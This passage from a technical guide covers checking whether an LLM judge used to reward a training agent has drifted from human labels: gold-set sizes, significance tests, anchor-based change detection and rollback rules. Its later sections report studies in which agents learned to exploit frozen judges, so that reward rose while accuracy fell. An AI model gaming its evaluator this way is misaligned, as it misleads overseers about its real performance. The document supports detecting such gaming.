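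$$\frac{1-2e_3}{1-2e} = 1 + 2e(1-e)$$

where $e_3$ is the error rate of the majority verdict. This factor can never exceed 1.5. With a fixed budget, three labels per item leave a third as many items, which makes the random error $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times as large. The gain in accuracy never makes up for this.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) is the source of this argument and proves a more general result. One label per item is the best use of a sufficiently large budget for finding out which of two pass–fail classifiers is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for several billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget, and found no exception among smaller budgets. If some items are more contested than others, majority votes help even less than the table suggests, because extra votes can't settle an item on which people are evenly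 split.

The theorem fails in three situations. The first is when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, as they would if the judge learned the labellers' mistakes. More single labels would then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The second is when majority voting improves the labels mainly where this favours the better classifier. The third is when unlabelled data is expensive to obtain. Running a web agent usually costs far less than labelling the run, but this may not be true of a robot.

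Dorner and Hardt also assume that the labels are collected without any information about the two classifiers. A developer who re-scores a gold set knows which verdicts changed. Label errors on unchanged items don't affect the difference, so it makes sense to collect one label per item at first and two more only where verdicts changed. In the example above, this takes 392 first labels and about 78 extra ones, or about 470 in total. All changed items need the extra labels, because checking only the apparent losses would remove false losses but leave false gains in place.

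Experiments on human ratings seem to give different answers about how many raters each item needs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the single-label rule. With a fixed budget, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) finds that the smallest sufficient budget almost always has more than ten raters per item.

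The difference comes mainly from what the researchers want to measure. Dorner and Hardt treat the majority opinion of the whole population as the correct answer, and disagreement as noise around it. The other two studies treat disagreement as part of what a model should reproduce. According to Pandita and colleagues, many raters per item help most with metrics that are sensitive to the full distribution of responses. For a judge that passes or fails runs, one label each on more items is better. If the judge has to predict that 60% of users would be satisfied, a single label is very weak evidence of whether it is right.

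Individual labellers also have habits that affect many items at once. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated these habits and found that tests which account for them need more labellers. For one dataset, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100. Giving each batch of items its own group of labellers increased the variance further. In a gold set with one label per item, the developer should assign items to labellers at random, so that no one person labels all the items of one kind.

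### Runs and pairs that share a task

The sample sizes above assume independent items, but runs of the same task aren't independent. The usual correction multiplies the number of items by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per task and $r$ is the correlation between the changes (the +1, −1 and 0 values) for items of the same task, which can be much lower than the correlation between their labels. With $m = 8$ and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.7, so detecting a 5-point drop with 10% of verdicts changed takes about 420 items instead of 245.

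Sets of pairs have the same problem. Four outputs to one prompt form six pairs, and each output appears in three of them. If the new judge overrates one long answer, its verdicts on all three pairs may reverse. With $r = 0.3$, 600 pairs from 100 prompts give only about as much information as 240 independent pairs.

The test has to take this into account too. Let $D_t$ be the number of matches lost on task $t$ minus the number gained. McNemar's test then becomes

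$$z = \frac{\sum_t D_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t D_t^2}}$$

In the earlier example, twelve verdicts became wrong and none became right. $z$ is 3.46 if those verdicts come from twelve different tasks, but only 1.73 if they come from three tasks with four runs each. With so few tasks, even 1.73 exaggerates the evidence, because three tasks would all move in the wrong direction by luck one time in eight.

To compute confidence intervals, the developer can resample whole tasks instead of single items. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* similarly resampled whole sequences of fourteen simulated customer-service cases, because a customer's trust carried over from one case to the next. Such intervals are reliable only if there are many groups to resample. When the agent takes little compute to run, it is simplest to include just one run per task.

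### Kappa, rare classes and graded scores

Kappa is less precise than percent agreement on the same items. A rough standard error, which ignores the uncertainty in the chance term, is

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n}}$$

A judge with 88% agreement and 68% chance agreement on 400 items has a kappa of 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.72. Uneven classes make the interval wider. The judge in the earlier example, which is right on 90% of each class, has a kappa on 400 items of $0.80 \pm 0.06$ if people pass half of them, but $0.43 \pm 0.17$ if they pass 95%. To compare two judge versions, the developer should resample the items, recalculate both kappas on each resample and look at the spread of the difference. Subtracting two separately calculated intervals would ignore that both versions judged the same items.

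Kappa values calculated on part of a set need particular care. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) scored 102 pairs of database entries themselves and agreed with a kappa of 0.90. On the 50 pairs that really matched, their kappa was only 0.73. Nearly all of those pairs had high scores, so the prevalence paradox lowers kappa here too.

The sample-size table also applies to the false-positive rate if $n$ is the number of rejected runs and $c$ is the share of verdicts on them that changed. If 20% of these verdicts changed, the developer needs 122 rejected runs to detect a rise of 10 points. If people reject 5% of the agent's output, a random sample would need about 2,440 runs to contain that many, so adding rejected runs on purpose is the only practical option. With 80 rejected runs, the developer can detect a rise of about 12 points.

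A single false-positive rate estimated from few runs is also very uncertain. If the judge wrongly passes 6 of 20 rejected runs, the 95% Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for single proportions, runs from 15% to 52%. Even if it passes none of the 20, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

Pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties, like other metrics that average a score over items, follows a more general rule:

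$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in score per item. For pass–fail verdicts, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{c}$. A pair that goes from correct to tied changes by only half a point, so it adds a quarter as much to $s^2$ as a pair that goes from correct to reversed.

### What thirty items can establish

The deception study used a small gold set to choose its judge. To qualify, a candidate had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on each of two sets of 30 dialogues, and people could reject at most 15% of the dialogues in which it had reported a lie. Two of the five candidates qualified. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because its kappa was 0.64 on one set, although it reached 1.00 on the other.

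That contrast comes from the five labels out of 60 that the model failed to match, all in one of the two sets. If errors fell at random, all five would land in the same set about 5% of the time. One more correct verdict would have raised the lower kappa to about 0.71.

Suppose half of the dialogues contain a lie. A kappa of 0.70 then requires about 26 matches out of 30. A judge with a true agreement of 80%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.60, would reach that threshold on one set about 26% of the time and on both sets about 7% of the time. A judge with a true agreement of 90% would pass on one set 82% of the time and on both 68% of the time, so requiring both would wrongly reject it about a third of the time.

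Thirty labelled items are almost useless for tracking a judge through training. If 10% of the judge's verdicts change, only three change, and all three would become wrong one time in eight even if changes in either direction were equally likely. To detect a drop at the 5% level, an exact test needs at least five verdicts to change, all from right to wrong, which is a 17-point drop in agreement. The mid-p version needs at least four, or a 13-point drop.

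### Estimating the agent's quality is a different problem

Two 2026 papers give sample-size rules for combining human labels with judge ratings to estimate how good a system's outputs are, such as the share of the shopping agent's runs that people would pass. It would be easy to misapply these rules to other questions. The judge rates all $N$ outputs, people label a random $n$ of them, and those labels are used to correct the judge's errors.

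*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from $n^*$, the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge. With $\rho$ as the correlation between human and judge ratings, the number of labels needed with a judge is

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

If $n^* = 200$ and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, 65 human labels are enough when the judge rates 2,000 outputs. Additional judge ratings help less and less, because the number of human labels, $n$, can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. Another example has two kinds of output, with 500 outputs of each, and $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The cheapest design uses 33 labels on the first kind and 61 on the second.

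Arawjo gives a rule for the effective sample size, meaning the number of human labels that would be equally informative without the judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

This is the same equation solved for $n^*$ instead of $n$. With 65 labels, 2,000 judge ratings and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, it gives an $n^*$ of about 201. Arawjo also uses simulations to set limits. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or version under comparison, and the software does not calculate anything with fewer than 15. The judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, where it makes the human labels as informative as about one and a half times as many, but it adds almost nothing below 0.2.

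Neither rule gives the number of labels needed to detect that the judge has got worse. Both take $\rho^2$ as given, but $\rho^2$ changes when the judge's ratings drift away from people's. A developer who wants to test the judge can't replace human labels with extra judge ratings.

The combined estimate of the agent's quality remains valid even if the judge gets worse during training, because people label a random sample of the current outputs. It only becomes less precise. If $\rho^2$ fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the 65 labels would be worth about 106 instead of 201. But this requires new labels at every iteration for which the developer wants an estimate, and labels on a core set from the start of the run can't replace them.

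## Running the check at every iteration and acting on the result

Even with a large gold set, much of the change in agreement from one iteration to the next is noise. To act on the agreement figures, a developer needs to compute them the same way every time and write a rule before training starts for how to respond when agreement falls.

### The routine

If the judge learns during training, the check belongs after each judge update and before the agent trains on the new verdicts. A problem found at that point costs one judge update. If the developer finds it an iteration later, the agent has already learned from the judge's mistakes. The steps are:

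1. Save the judge's weights, prompt, decoding settings and the program that reads its verdicts.
2. Score the whole core set several times with the settings that training uses. If the judge compares pairs, show it each pair in both orders.
3. Count the missing and unreadable verdicts.
4. Compute the headline metric and the error rates beside it, for the whole set and for each class of items.
5. Count the matches lost and gained since the starting judge and since the previous judge.
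6. Apply the decision rule.

A developer can't save the weights of a judge that runs behind a provider's interface, and the provider may withdraw the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models graded essays, and each also scored the same twelve "canary" essays at several points to check for changes in the model. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed on all twelve partway through because its provider had restricted access. A developer in that position can't return to the old judge, so it makes sense to test a replacement on the core set before the run starts.

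### Measuring the judge's own noise

Scoring the set more than once with an unchanged judge shows how many verdicts vary between runs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured this for five judges that decide whether an agent behaved safely. Each judge received the same prompt three times at temperature 0. The share of verdict pairs that differed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

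They then reworded the judges' instructions without changing the meaning and subtracted the noise from the share of verdicts that changed. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, which would have made it look like the least stable judge, but only about one percentage point of that exceeded its noise. The same subtraction works when a judge is updated.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

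Average scores vary less than single verdicts, but they can still vary by as much as the differences being measured. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as wide as the gap between models with neighbouring ranks.

Suppose a share $q$ of verdicts differ between two passes of an unchanged judge. If the developer averages $k$ passes over $n$ items for each version, noise adds a standard error of

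$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{kn}}$$

to the difference between two versions. With 8% noise and 400 items, this is 1.4 percentage points for one pass, 0.8 for three and 0.6 for five. At the price given earlier, five passes cost about 25 dollars per iteration. An item's change can then be a fraction, so the developer divides the average change by its standard error instead of counting whole verdicts for McNemar's test.

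Averaging the agreement of several passes estimates how often a single verdict agrees with people, which is what matters if training uses one verdict per run. Taking a majority vote on each item instead measures the agreement of a steadier judge than the one that rewards the agent, unless training also takes a vote. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of fifty verdicts 86.6% of the time, while the majority of eleven matched it 95% of the time.

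The judge needs to see each pair in both orders because judges can favour a position. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Self-preference may explain part of this, since the same model had written one response in each pair. If the judge picks the human-preferred output in only one of the two orders, the pair gets half credit, like a tie. The log should include the share of such pairs, since a rise means the judge relies more on position.

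### Comparing with the starting judge and the previous one

A developer who compares each judge only with its predecessor could miss a ten-point decline in agreement. Suppose every update of the shopping agent's judge loses 10 matches on the 400-item gold set and gains 6. Agreement falls by one point per iteration, and McNemar's $z$ is $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$ each time, below the threshold of 1.645. After ten iterations, agreement has fallen from 80% to 70%. If the latest judge has lost 60 matches and gained 20 relative to the original, $z$ for that comparison is $40/\sqrt{80} \approx 4.5$.

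Comparing only with the starting judge can also miss a problem. If agreement rises from 80% to 85% over four iterations and the fifth update brings it back to 80%, this comparison shows no change, although the last update was clearly harmful. Comparing with the previous judge as well reveals the drop and shows which update to examine.

Comparing each new judge with the best one so far will tend to make later judges look worse even if they aren't, because the best of several noisy agreement scores is usually partly due to luck.

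### Repeated testing

If the judge never gets worse, the probability of at least one false alarm in twenty independent checks at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Checks on a gold set aren't independent, because they share items and often a reference. If the judge never changes and the developer compares twenty noisy passes with the same first pass, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 34%. That is far too high if every alarm stops the training run.

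The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each uses a level of 0.25%, so $z$ must exceed 2.81. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. However, detecting a 5-point drop with 80% power when 10% of verdicts change then takes about 530 labelled items instead of 245. Comparing each new judge with both the starting judge and the previous one doubles the number of tests.

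This correction also requires the developer to decide in advance how many tests to run. That is easy for ten training iterations, but not for monitoring with no fixed end.

### Li's anchor test

The anchor method that Li uses to tell a changed judge from a changed product has no such limit. The judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few live items (outputs of the product). If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human label, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

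$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

It is 0.5 when the judge's score matches the human label, higher when the judge is too generous, and lower when the judge is too harsh. The baseline $g_0$ is the original judge's average gap over all anchors.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. To test for leniency, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after every anchor by

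$$1 + \lambda\,(g - g_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. For a pass–fail judge that wrongly passes 10% of the anchors and wrongly fails 10%, $g_0$ is 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, each wrong pass multiplies the stake by 1.5, each wrong failure halves it, and each match leaves it alone. The average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the judge now wrongly passes 20% and wrongly fails 5%, the stake tends to grow and typically reaches 40 after about 80 anchors.

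In a fair game, the probability that a stake of 1 ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore check the result after every anchor and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen limit. Adding a second bet on harshness with the same threshold brings the total false-alarm rate to at most 5%.

Li tested this on chatbot responses and on summaries, using streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed at item 300. The first change was the Gemini update from 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. How often the test detected this change depended strongly on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored an anchor.

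| Anchors | Live items per anchor scored | Detected, chatbot responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Each figure comes from 60 simulated streams. With 200 anchors on chatbot responses, the median delay was about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. Another comparison in the paper gives 97% instead of 100% for this setting, possibly because it excludes alarms raised before the change.

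The second change was the stricter prompt, whose lower scores could look like a worse product. Li ran a separate product test on the scores of live items, and attributed the change to the judge if the anchor test raised an alarm before the product test or within a set number of items after it. With a window of 50 items, this rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot responses. With a window of 300, it made this error in 10 of the 120 chatbot runs and in none of the 120 runs on summaries. The rule was unreliable when there were too few anchors. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used only 50 anchors, the product test usually raised its alarm first, and the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

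Li also tried the common practice of applying an ordinary z-test to a sliding window after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, rarely raised false alarms after calibration, but it detected the version update in only 8% of the chatbot streams.

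For a developer training an agent, the method is most useful with a hosted judge that might change in the middle of an iteration. If the judge changes only at known updates, re-scoring the whole core set after each one is simpler. The test also has three limitations:

- It compares average gaps, so equal increases in wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. Betting on mismatches between judge and label would detect a fall in agreement directly.
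- The guarantee relies on an exact baseline. Li replayed stored scores, so the unchanged judge always gave the same score to the same anchor. With a noisy live judge, the developer has to estimate the baseline from many passes, and any error in it can cause false alarms.
- It tests for any change in the average gap. A trained judge changes at every update, so the developer should instead test whether it has got worse by more than a set tolerance.

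Li's product test checks only for falling scores. In training, a sudden rise in reward is as good a reason as a fall to re-score the gold set, because the judge may have become more lenient.

When scores are on a graded scale, a change in the average can also be much easier to detect than a loss of agreement. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, five version changes shifted the average essay score by 19 to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Re-scoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. With 20 essays, a test based on quadratic-weighted kappa detected even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it didn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

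### No significant drop is not proof of safety

Finding no significant drop may only mean that the gold set is too small. Before continuing, the developer should therefore check whether the data rule out a drop large enough to matter. This requires a tolerance $\delta$, such as 5 percentage points. If $d$ is the measured drop and $c$ the share of verdicts that changed, the drop is within tolerance when the upper limit of its interval is below $\delta$:

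$$d + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{c-d^2}{n}} < \delta$$

If true agreement has fallen by exactly $\delta$, the judge passes this test only about 5% of the time.

The essay study shows how the two questions can have different answers. It allowed quadratic-weighted kappa to change by up to 0.02 in either direction. Between two generations of Llama models, the interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. Because that interval includes zero and extends past +0.02, it shows neither that agreement changed nor that it stayed within the tolerance. None of the five version changes passed the test for staying within the tolerance.

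Even if agreement hasn't changed, a gold set of 400 items with 10% of verdicts changed can only rule out drops larger than 2.6 points. A tolerance of 2 points would therefore fail most good judges. The false-positive rate needs its own, wider tolerance, because 80 rejected runs with 20% of verdicts changed can only rule out rises larger than about 8 points.

### A decision rule and ten iterations

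For the shopping agent's judge, suppose the developer chooses a tolerance of 5 points and plans ten iterations. Two comparisons per iteration make twenty tests, so a drop counts as significant if $z$ exceeds 2.81. The rule is:

- **Continue** if the upper limit of the drop since the start is below 5 points and the drop since the previous judge isn't significant.
- **Roll back** if the drop since the start is significant and at least 5 points.
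- **Investigate** in every other case. Meanwhile, the agent trains with the last judge that passed, or waits.

The table applies the rule to an invented run. Agreement starts at 320 matches out of 400. The judge keeps receiving updates during the first investigation so that the table shows how the drop builds up.

| Iteration | Matches | Lost / gained since start | Lost / gained since previous | Drop since start, in points (upper limit) | Outcome |
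|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 8 / 10 | 8 / 10 | −0.5 (1.2) | Continue |
| 2 | 318 | 14 / 12 | 10 / 6 | 0.5 (2.6) | Continue |
| 3 | 314 | 19 / 13 | 9 / 5 | 1.5 (3.8) | Continue |
| 4 | 310 | 25 / 15 | 10 / 6 | 2.5 (5.1) | Investigate |
| 5 | 306 | 31 / 17 | 11 / 7 | 3.5 (6.3) | Investigate |
| 6 | 302 | 37 / 19 | 10 / 6 | 4.5 (7.6) | Investigate |
| 7 | 296 | 45 / 21 | 12 / 6 | 6.0 (9.3) | Roll back to 3 |
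| 8 | 316 | 22 / 18 | 7 / 9 | 1.0 (3.6) | Continue |
| 9 | 334 | 23 / 37 | 6 / 24 | −3.5 (−0.3) | Continue |
| 10 | 316 | 33 / 29 | 24 / 6 | 1.0 (4.2) | Investigate |

In iteration 4, neither comparison is significant, but the data no longer rule out a 5-point drop. The developer can settle this with the unlabelled pool from the previous section. If the starting judge and the new one both score 2,000 pool runs and disagree on 10% of them, people have to label those 200 runs, which takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The margin around the measured drop then shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.2. If the drop is still 2.5 points, the upper limit is 3.7 and training can continue.

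By iteration 7, the drop since the start is significant ($z = 2.95$), although no single update caused a significant loss. The developer restores the judge from iteration 3. If the agent has trained on verdicts from later judges, the developer should also restore the agent from iteration 3. The developer then compares the iteration 8 judge with the restored one. In iteration 10, agreement is only one point below the start, but the last update lost 24 matches and gained 6 ($z = 3.29$), so the developer should examine that update.

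### Finding the cause

The developer should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, beginning with unreadable answers. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the instructions changed 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond noise when they excluded unreadable answers, but 26.6% when they counted each one as a change. If the share of unreadable answers has risen since the last iteration, the developer should fix that before drawing conclusions about how the judge evaluates answers.

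Next, the developer can run the saved starting judge on the core set again. If its verdicts differ from its old ones by more than noise, something other than training has changed, such as the software that runs the model or the way the model receives screenshots.

Small edits to the prompt are another common cause. Weng and colleagues had three annotators confirm that each rewording kept the original meaning, but moving the exceptions in a safety policy into a separate section still changed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts beyond noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge they tested, changed no more verdicts than its noise would explain. They also added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review dates, which changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, though noise probably accounts for part of this. The judge's prompt therefore shouldn't include an iteration number or today's date.

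If none of this explains the drop, the developer can try breaking down the changed verdicts by human label, task, length and class of item. If nearly all the new errors are wrong passes spread over every task, the judge has probably become more lenient overall. If the new errors are all on long runs, the judge may have learned to ignore the middle of the record. With twenty subgroups, one will probably look bad by chance, so a pattern in one of them needs checking on other labelled runs.

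### Relabelling the changed verdicts

A lost match can also mean that the judge is now right and the stored label is wrong. To check this, new labellers should review all the changed items, including the apparent gains, mixed with an equal number of unchanged items, without seeing the verdicts or the old labels. If labellers see only changed items, they may guess that every item is disputed and look for faults they would normally overlook. The unchanged items also show how often new labellers contradict old labels in general.

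For iteration 7 in the example, this means 66 changed items and 66 unchanged ones, or 44 hours of work with one label each. Suppose the new labels contradict 6 of the 66 old labels on unchanged items, 15 of the 45 on lost matches and 3 of the 21 on gained matches. The 15 contradicted losses are really gains, and the 3 contradicted gains are really losses. This leaves $30 + 3 = 33$ losses and $18 + 15 = 33$ gains, so the judge hasn't become worse and the developer can reinstate it.

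Until someone has relabelled the whole gold set, it is better to save the corrected labels as a separate version and use them only to interpret this comparison. If people correct only the labels that the new judge disagrees with, its agreement can only rise, while its errors on other items stay hidden.

### Repairing the judge

If the scores have shifted by a similar amount everywhere, the developer may be able to correct them instead of going back to an old judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this by estimating each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it from the scores. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, the correction reduced the share of essays that one harsh judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. If the agent being trained learns to exploit wrong passes, the correction could do more harm than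 the original harshness.

A revised prompt can correct errors that a constant adjustment can't. Kleinkop and colleagues compared revising a judge's prompt on a fixed schedule with revising it whenever its average error on recent items passed a threshold. The second approach did at least as well in seven of eight configurations. The best configuration looked at only the last 20 items and had an average error of 0.47 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, but it required more revisions. These experiments assumed an immediate human score for every item, which is unrealistic when a label takes 20 minutes. The items used to revise the prompt must come from outside the gold set.

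### When people change their standards

The stored labels record what people thought at the start. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people writing criteria for a model's outputs, found that grading changed the criteria, and called this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others refined existing ones. For example, a labeller for the shopping agent might pass carts that contain the right boots until they see one with an unwanted two-year insurance plan, and then start to check every cart for extras.

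*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such people have changed their standards or are only reacting to the outputs in front of them. If their standards have changed, the old labels in a gold set are out of date, but if labellers only care about extras after seeing a batch full of them, the new labels may be less reliable than the old.

Educational testing has long used trend scoring to detect changes in human standards. When an exam question returns in a later year, testing organisations have current raters score some of the old answers again. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the scoring system compares these new scores with the old ones. According to NCES, the statistics agency that runs the assessment, agreement across years should be about as high as agreement between two raters was in the earlier year. It should be close to 100%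 for a simple mathematics item, but 60% is acceptable for a writing task with six score points.

Teams can do the same with a gold set by mixing old core items, unmarked, into later labelling batches. If two labellers agreed on 89% of runs at the start and new labels match the old ones equally often, there is no sign that the labelling standard has changed, but if only 75% match, it probably has. With 100 old items, the standard error is 3 to 4 percentage points, so a single batch can reveal only a large change.

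How old items are selected can make scoring appear to drift. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, point out that the usual statistics for trend scoring assume the wrong sampling model. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that only an analysis that accounted for this selection was effective.

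For example, suppose 80% of runs are good and every labeller, old or new, gives 10% of runs the wrong pass–fail label. The developer picks 100 old runs labelled "pass" and 100 labelled "fail". Many of the "fail" labels were mistakes, because good runs are common. New labellers will pass about 35 of the runs labelled "fail" and 88 of those labelled "pass", or 61% of the sample instead of 50%. They will seem more lenient than the old labellers, although their error rate is the same. Weighting each group by its share of all runs, as for an enriched gold set, removes the effect.

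Trained raters can score very consistently over time. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in 2019, in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. In total, these shifts changed students' results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. These raters worked within an established testing programme, while the participants Shankar and colleagues observed were still working out their own criteria. Written guidelines and practice before the first gold label should therefore prevent much of the drift.

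If the standard has really changed, the developer should update the guidelines and have people relabel the whole core set. The stored verdicts of all earlier judges remain usable, so a script can recalculate every past agreement figure against the new labels without calling any judge again.

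## Adding newly labelled items as the agent's outputs change

A core set can't reveal errors that the judge makes only on outputs the agent has recently learned to produce. To find them, people have to label fresh slices, which are samples of the current agent's outputs. Experiments with frozen judges show that these errors can become large.

### Frozen judges that became less accurate

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with frozen judges providing the reward. Each judge saw the problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer. Wang had the answer key, so could check the judge's verdicts throughout training. A solution counted as accepted if its score reached a threshold Wang set before training, at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

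The table shows four of the judges, all with the same 0.5-billion-parameter agent. The last two columns cover the agent's answers to 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150.

| Judge | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate in steps 101–150 | Held-out answers accepted | Held-out answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
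| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The held-out figures also put an upper limit on the judge's agreement with the answer key. At step 150, the 3B judge accepted 91% of the answers but only 25% were correct, so it wrongly accepted at least 66% of all answers. Agreement was therefore at most 34%, compared with a maximum of 76% before training. Re-scoring a set of answers from before training would not have shown this.

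The starting error rate was a poor predictor of later error. Three of these judges began with false-positive rates of 27% or 28% and ended between 76% and 89%. The 3B judge's rate rose quickly, getting halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a similar decline with larger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. During training, they tracked the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the agent's answers to held-out problems. When the judge saw only the agent's solution, the correlation fell steadily. Reward kept rising even as accuracy declined from its peak.

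In a second set of runs, the model also learned to write short critiques of its own solutions, and the judge read the critique before deciding. The correlation then stayed stable for much longer. How well a frozen judge handles new outputs therefore depends partly on what else it reads.

A frozen reward doesn't always fail, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses a 26-billion-parameter judge to estimate the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then used it unchanged to train a 1.7-billion-parameter agent. Over the agent's 25,600 training answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so the judge never overestimated the agent's accuracy on average.

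In a separate run on problems that the agent mostly failed, the reward was too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Even there, the share of wrong answers that the judge marked as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training.

It isn't clear why the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* held up when Wang's did not. Both it and Wang's 7B judge, whose false-positive rate nearly tripled, were about 15 times as large as the agent they scored. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the training algorithm penalised the agent for moving far from its starting behaviour, which Wang's did not. The study had only one run per reward, all on maths, so it can't show which of these differences mattered.

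All three studies used answer keys or reference answers as labels instead of human judgements. Labelling new answers therefore took almost no effort, and there was little room for disagreement about what was correct. The studies show that an unchanged judge can become much less accurate on new outputs, but they don't show how far agreement with people would fall for an agent that shops or writes reports.

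### Drawing a fresh slice

Newly labelled items need to include new kinds of outputs, not just new tasks. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested this on a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. The model was 72.3% accurate at choosing between two English summaries. When they translated only the source texts into French, Spanish or German, accuracy averaged 70.3%. It fell to 65.7% when they translated only the summaries, and to 64.4% when they translated both.

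Translation is a crude substitute for the changes that training produces, and the reward model was small by current standards. But the result supports labelling new samples of the current agent's outputs instead of writing new tasks and having an old version of the agent attempt them.

The slice should be a random sample with known selection probabilities, like the first gold set. If people can label only a few runs, it makes sense to draw more of them from the runs the judge accepted. In Wang's experiment with the 3B judge, at least 42% of the accepted held-out answers were wrong before training and at least 73% at step 150. Labelling 50 accepted answers at each point would have been enough to detect a rise of that size. The slice should also include some rejected runs, because without them the developer can't calculate agreement or the false-negative rate.

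Meta added newly labelled test items throughout the development of its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Annotators compared pairs of answers in weekly batches, and the developers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test their reward models. They collected new comparisons from the latest chat models before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it learned from. They also included answers from the previous chat model in the next annotation round, so they could compare the two models on new prompts at no extra cost.

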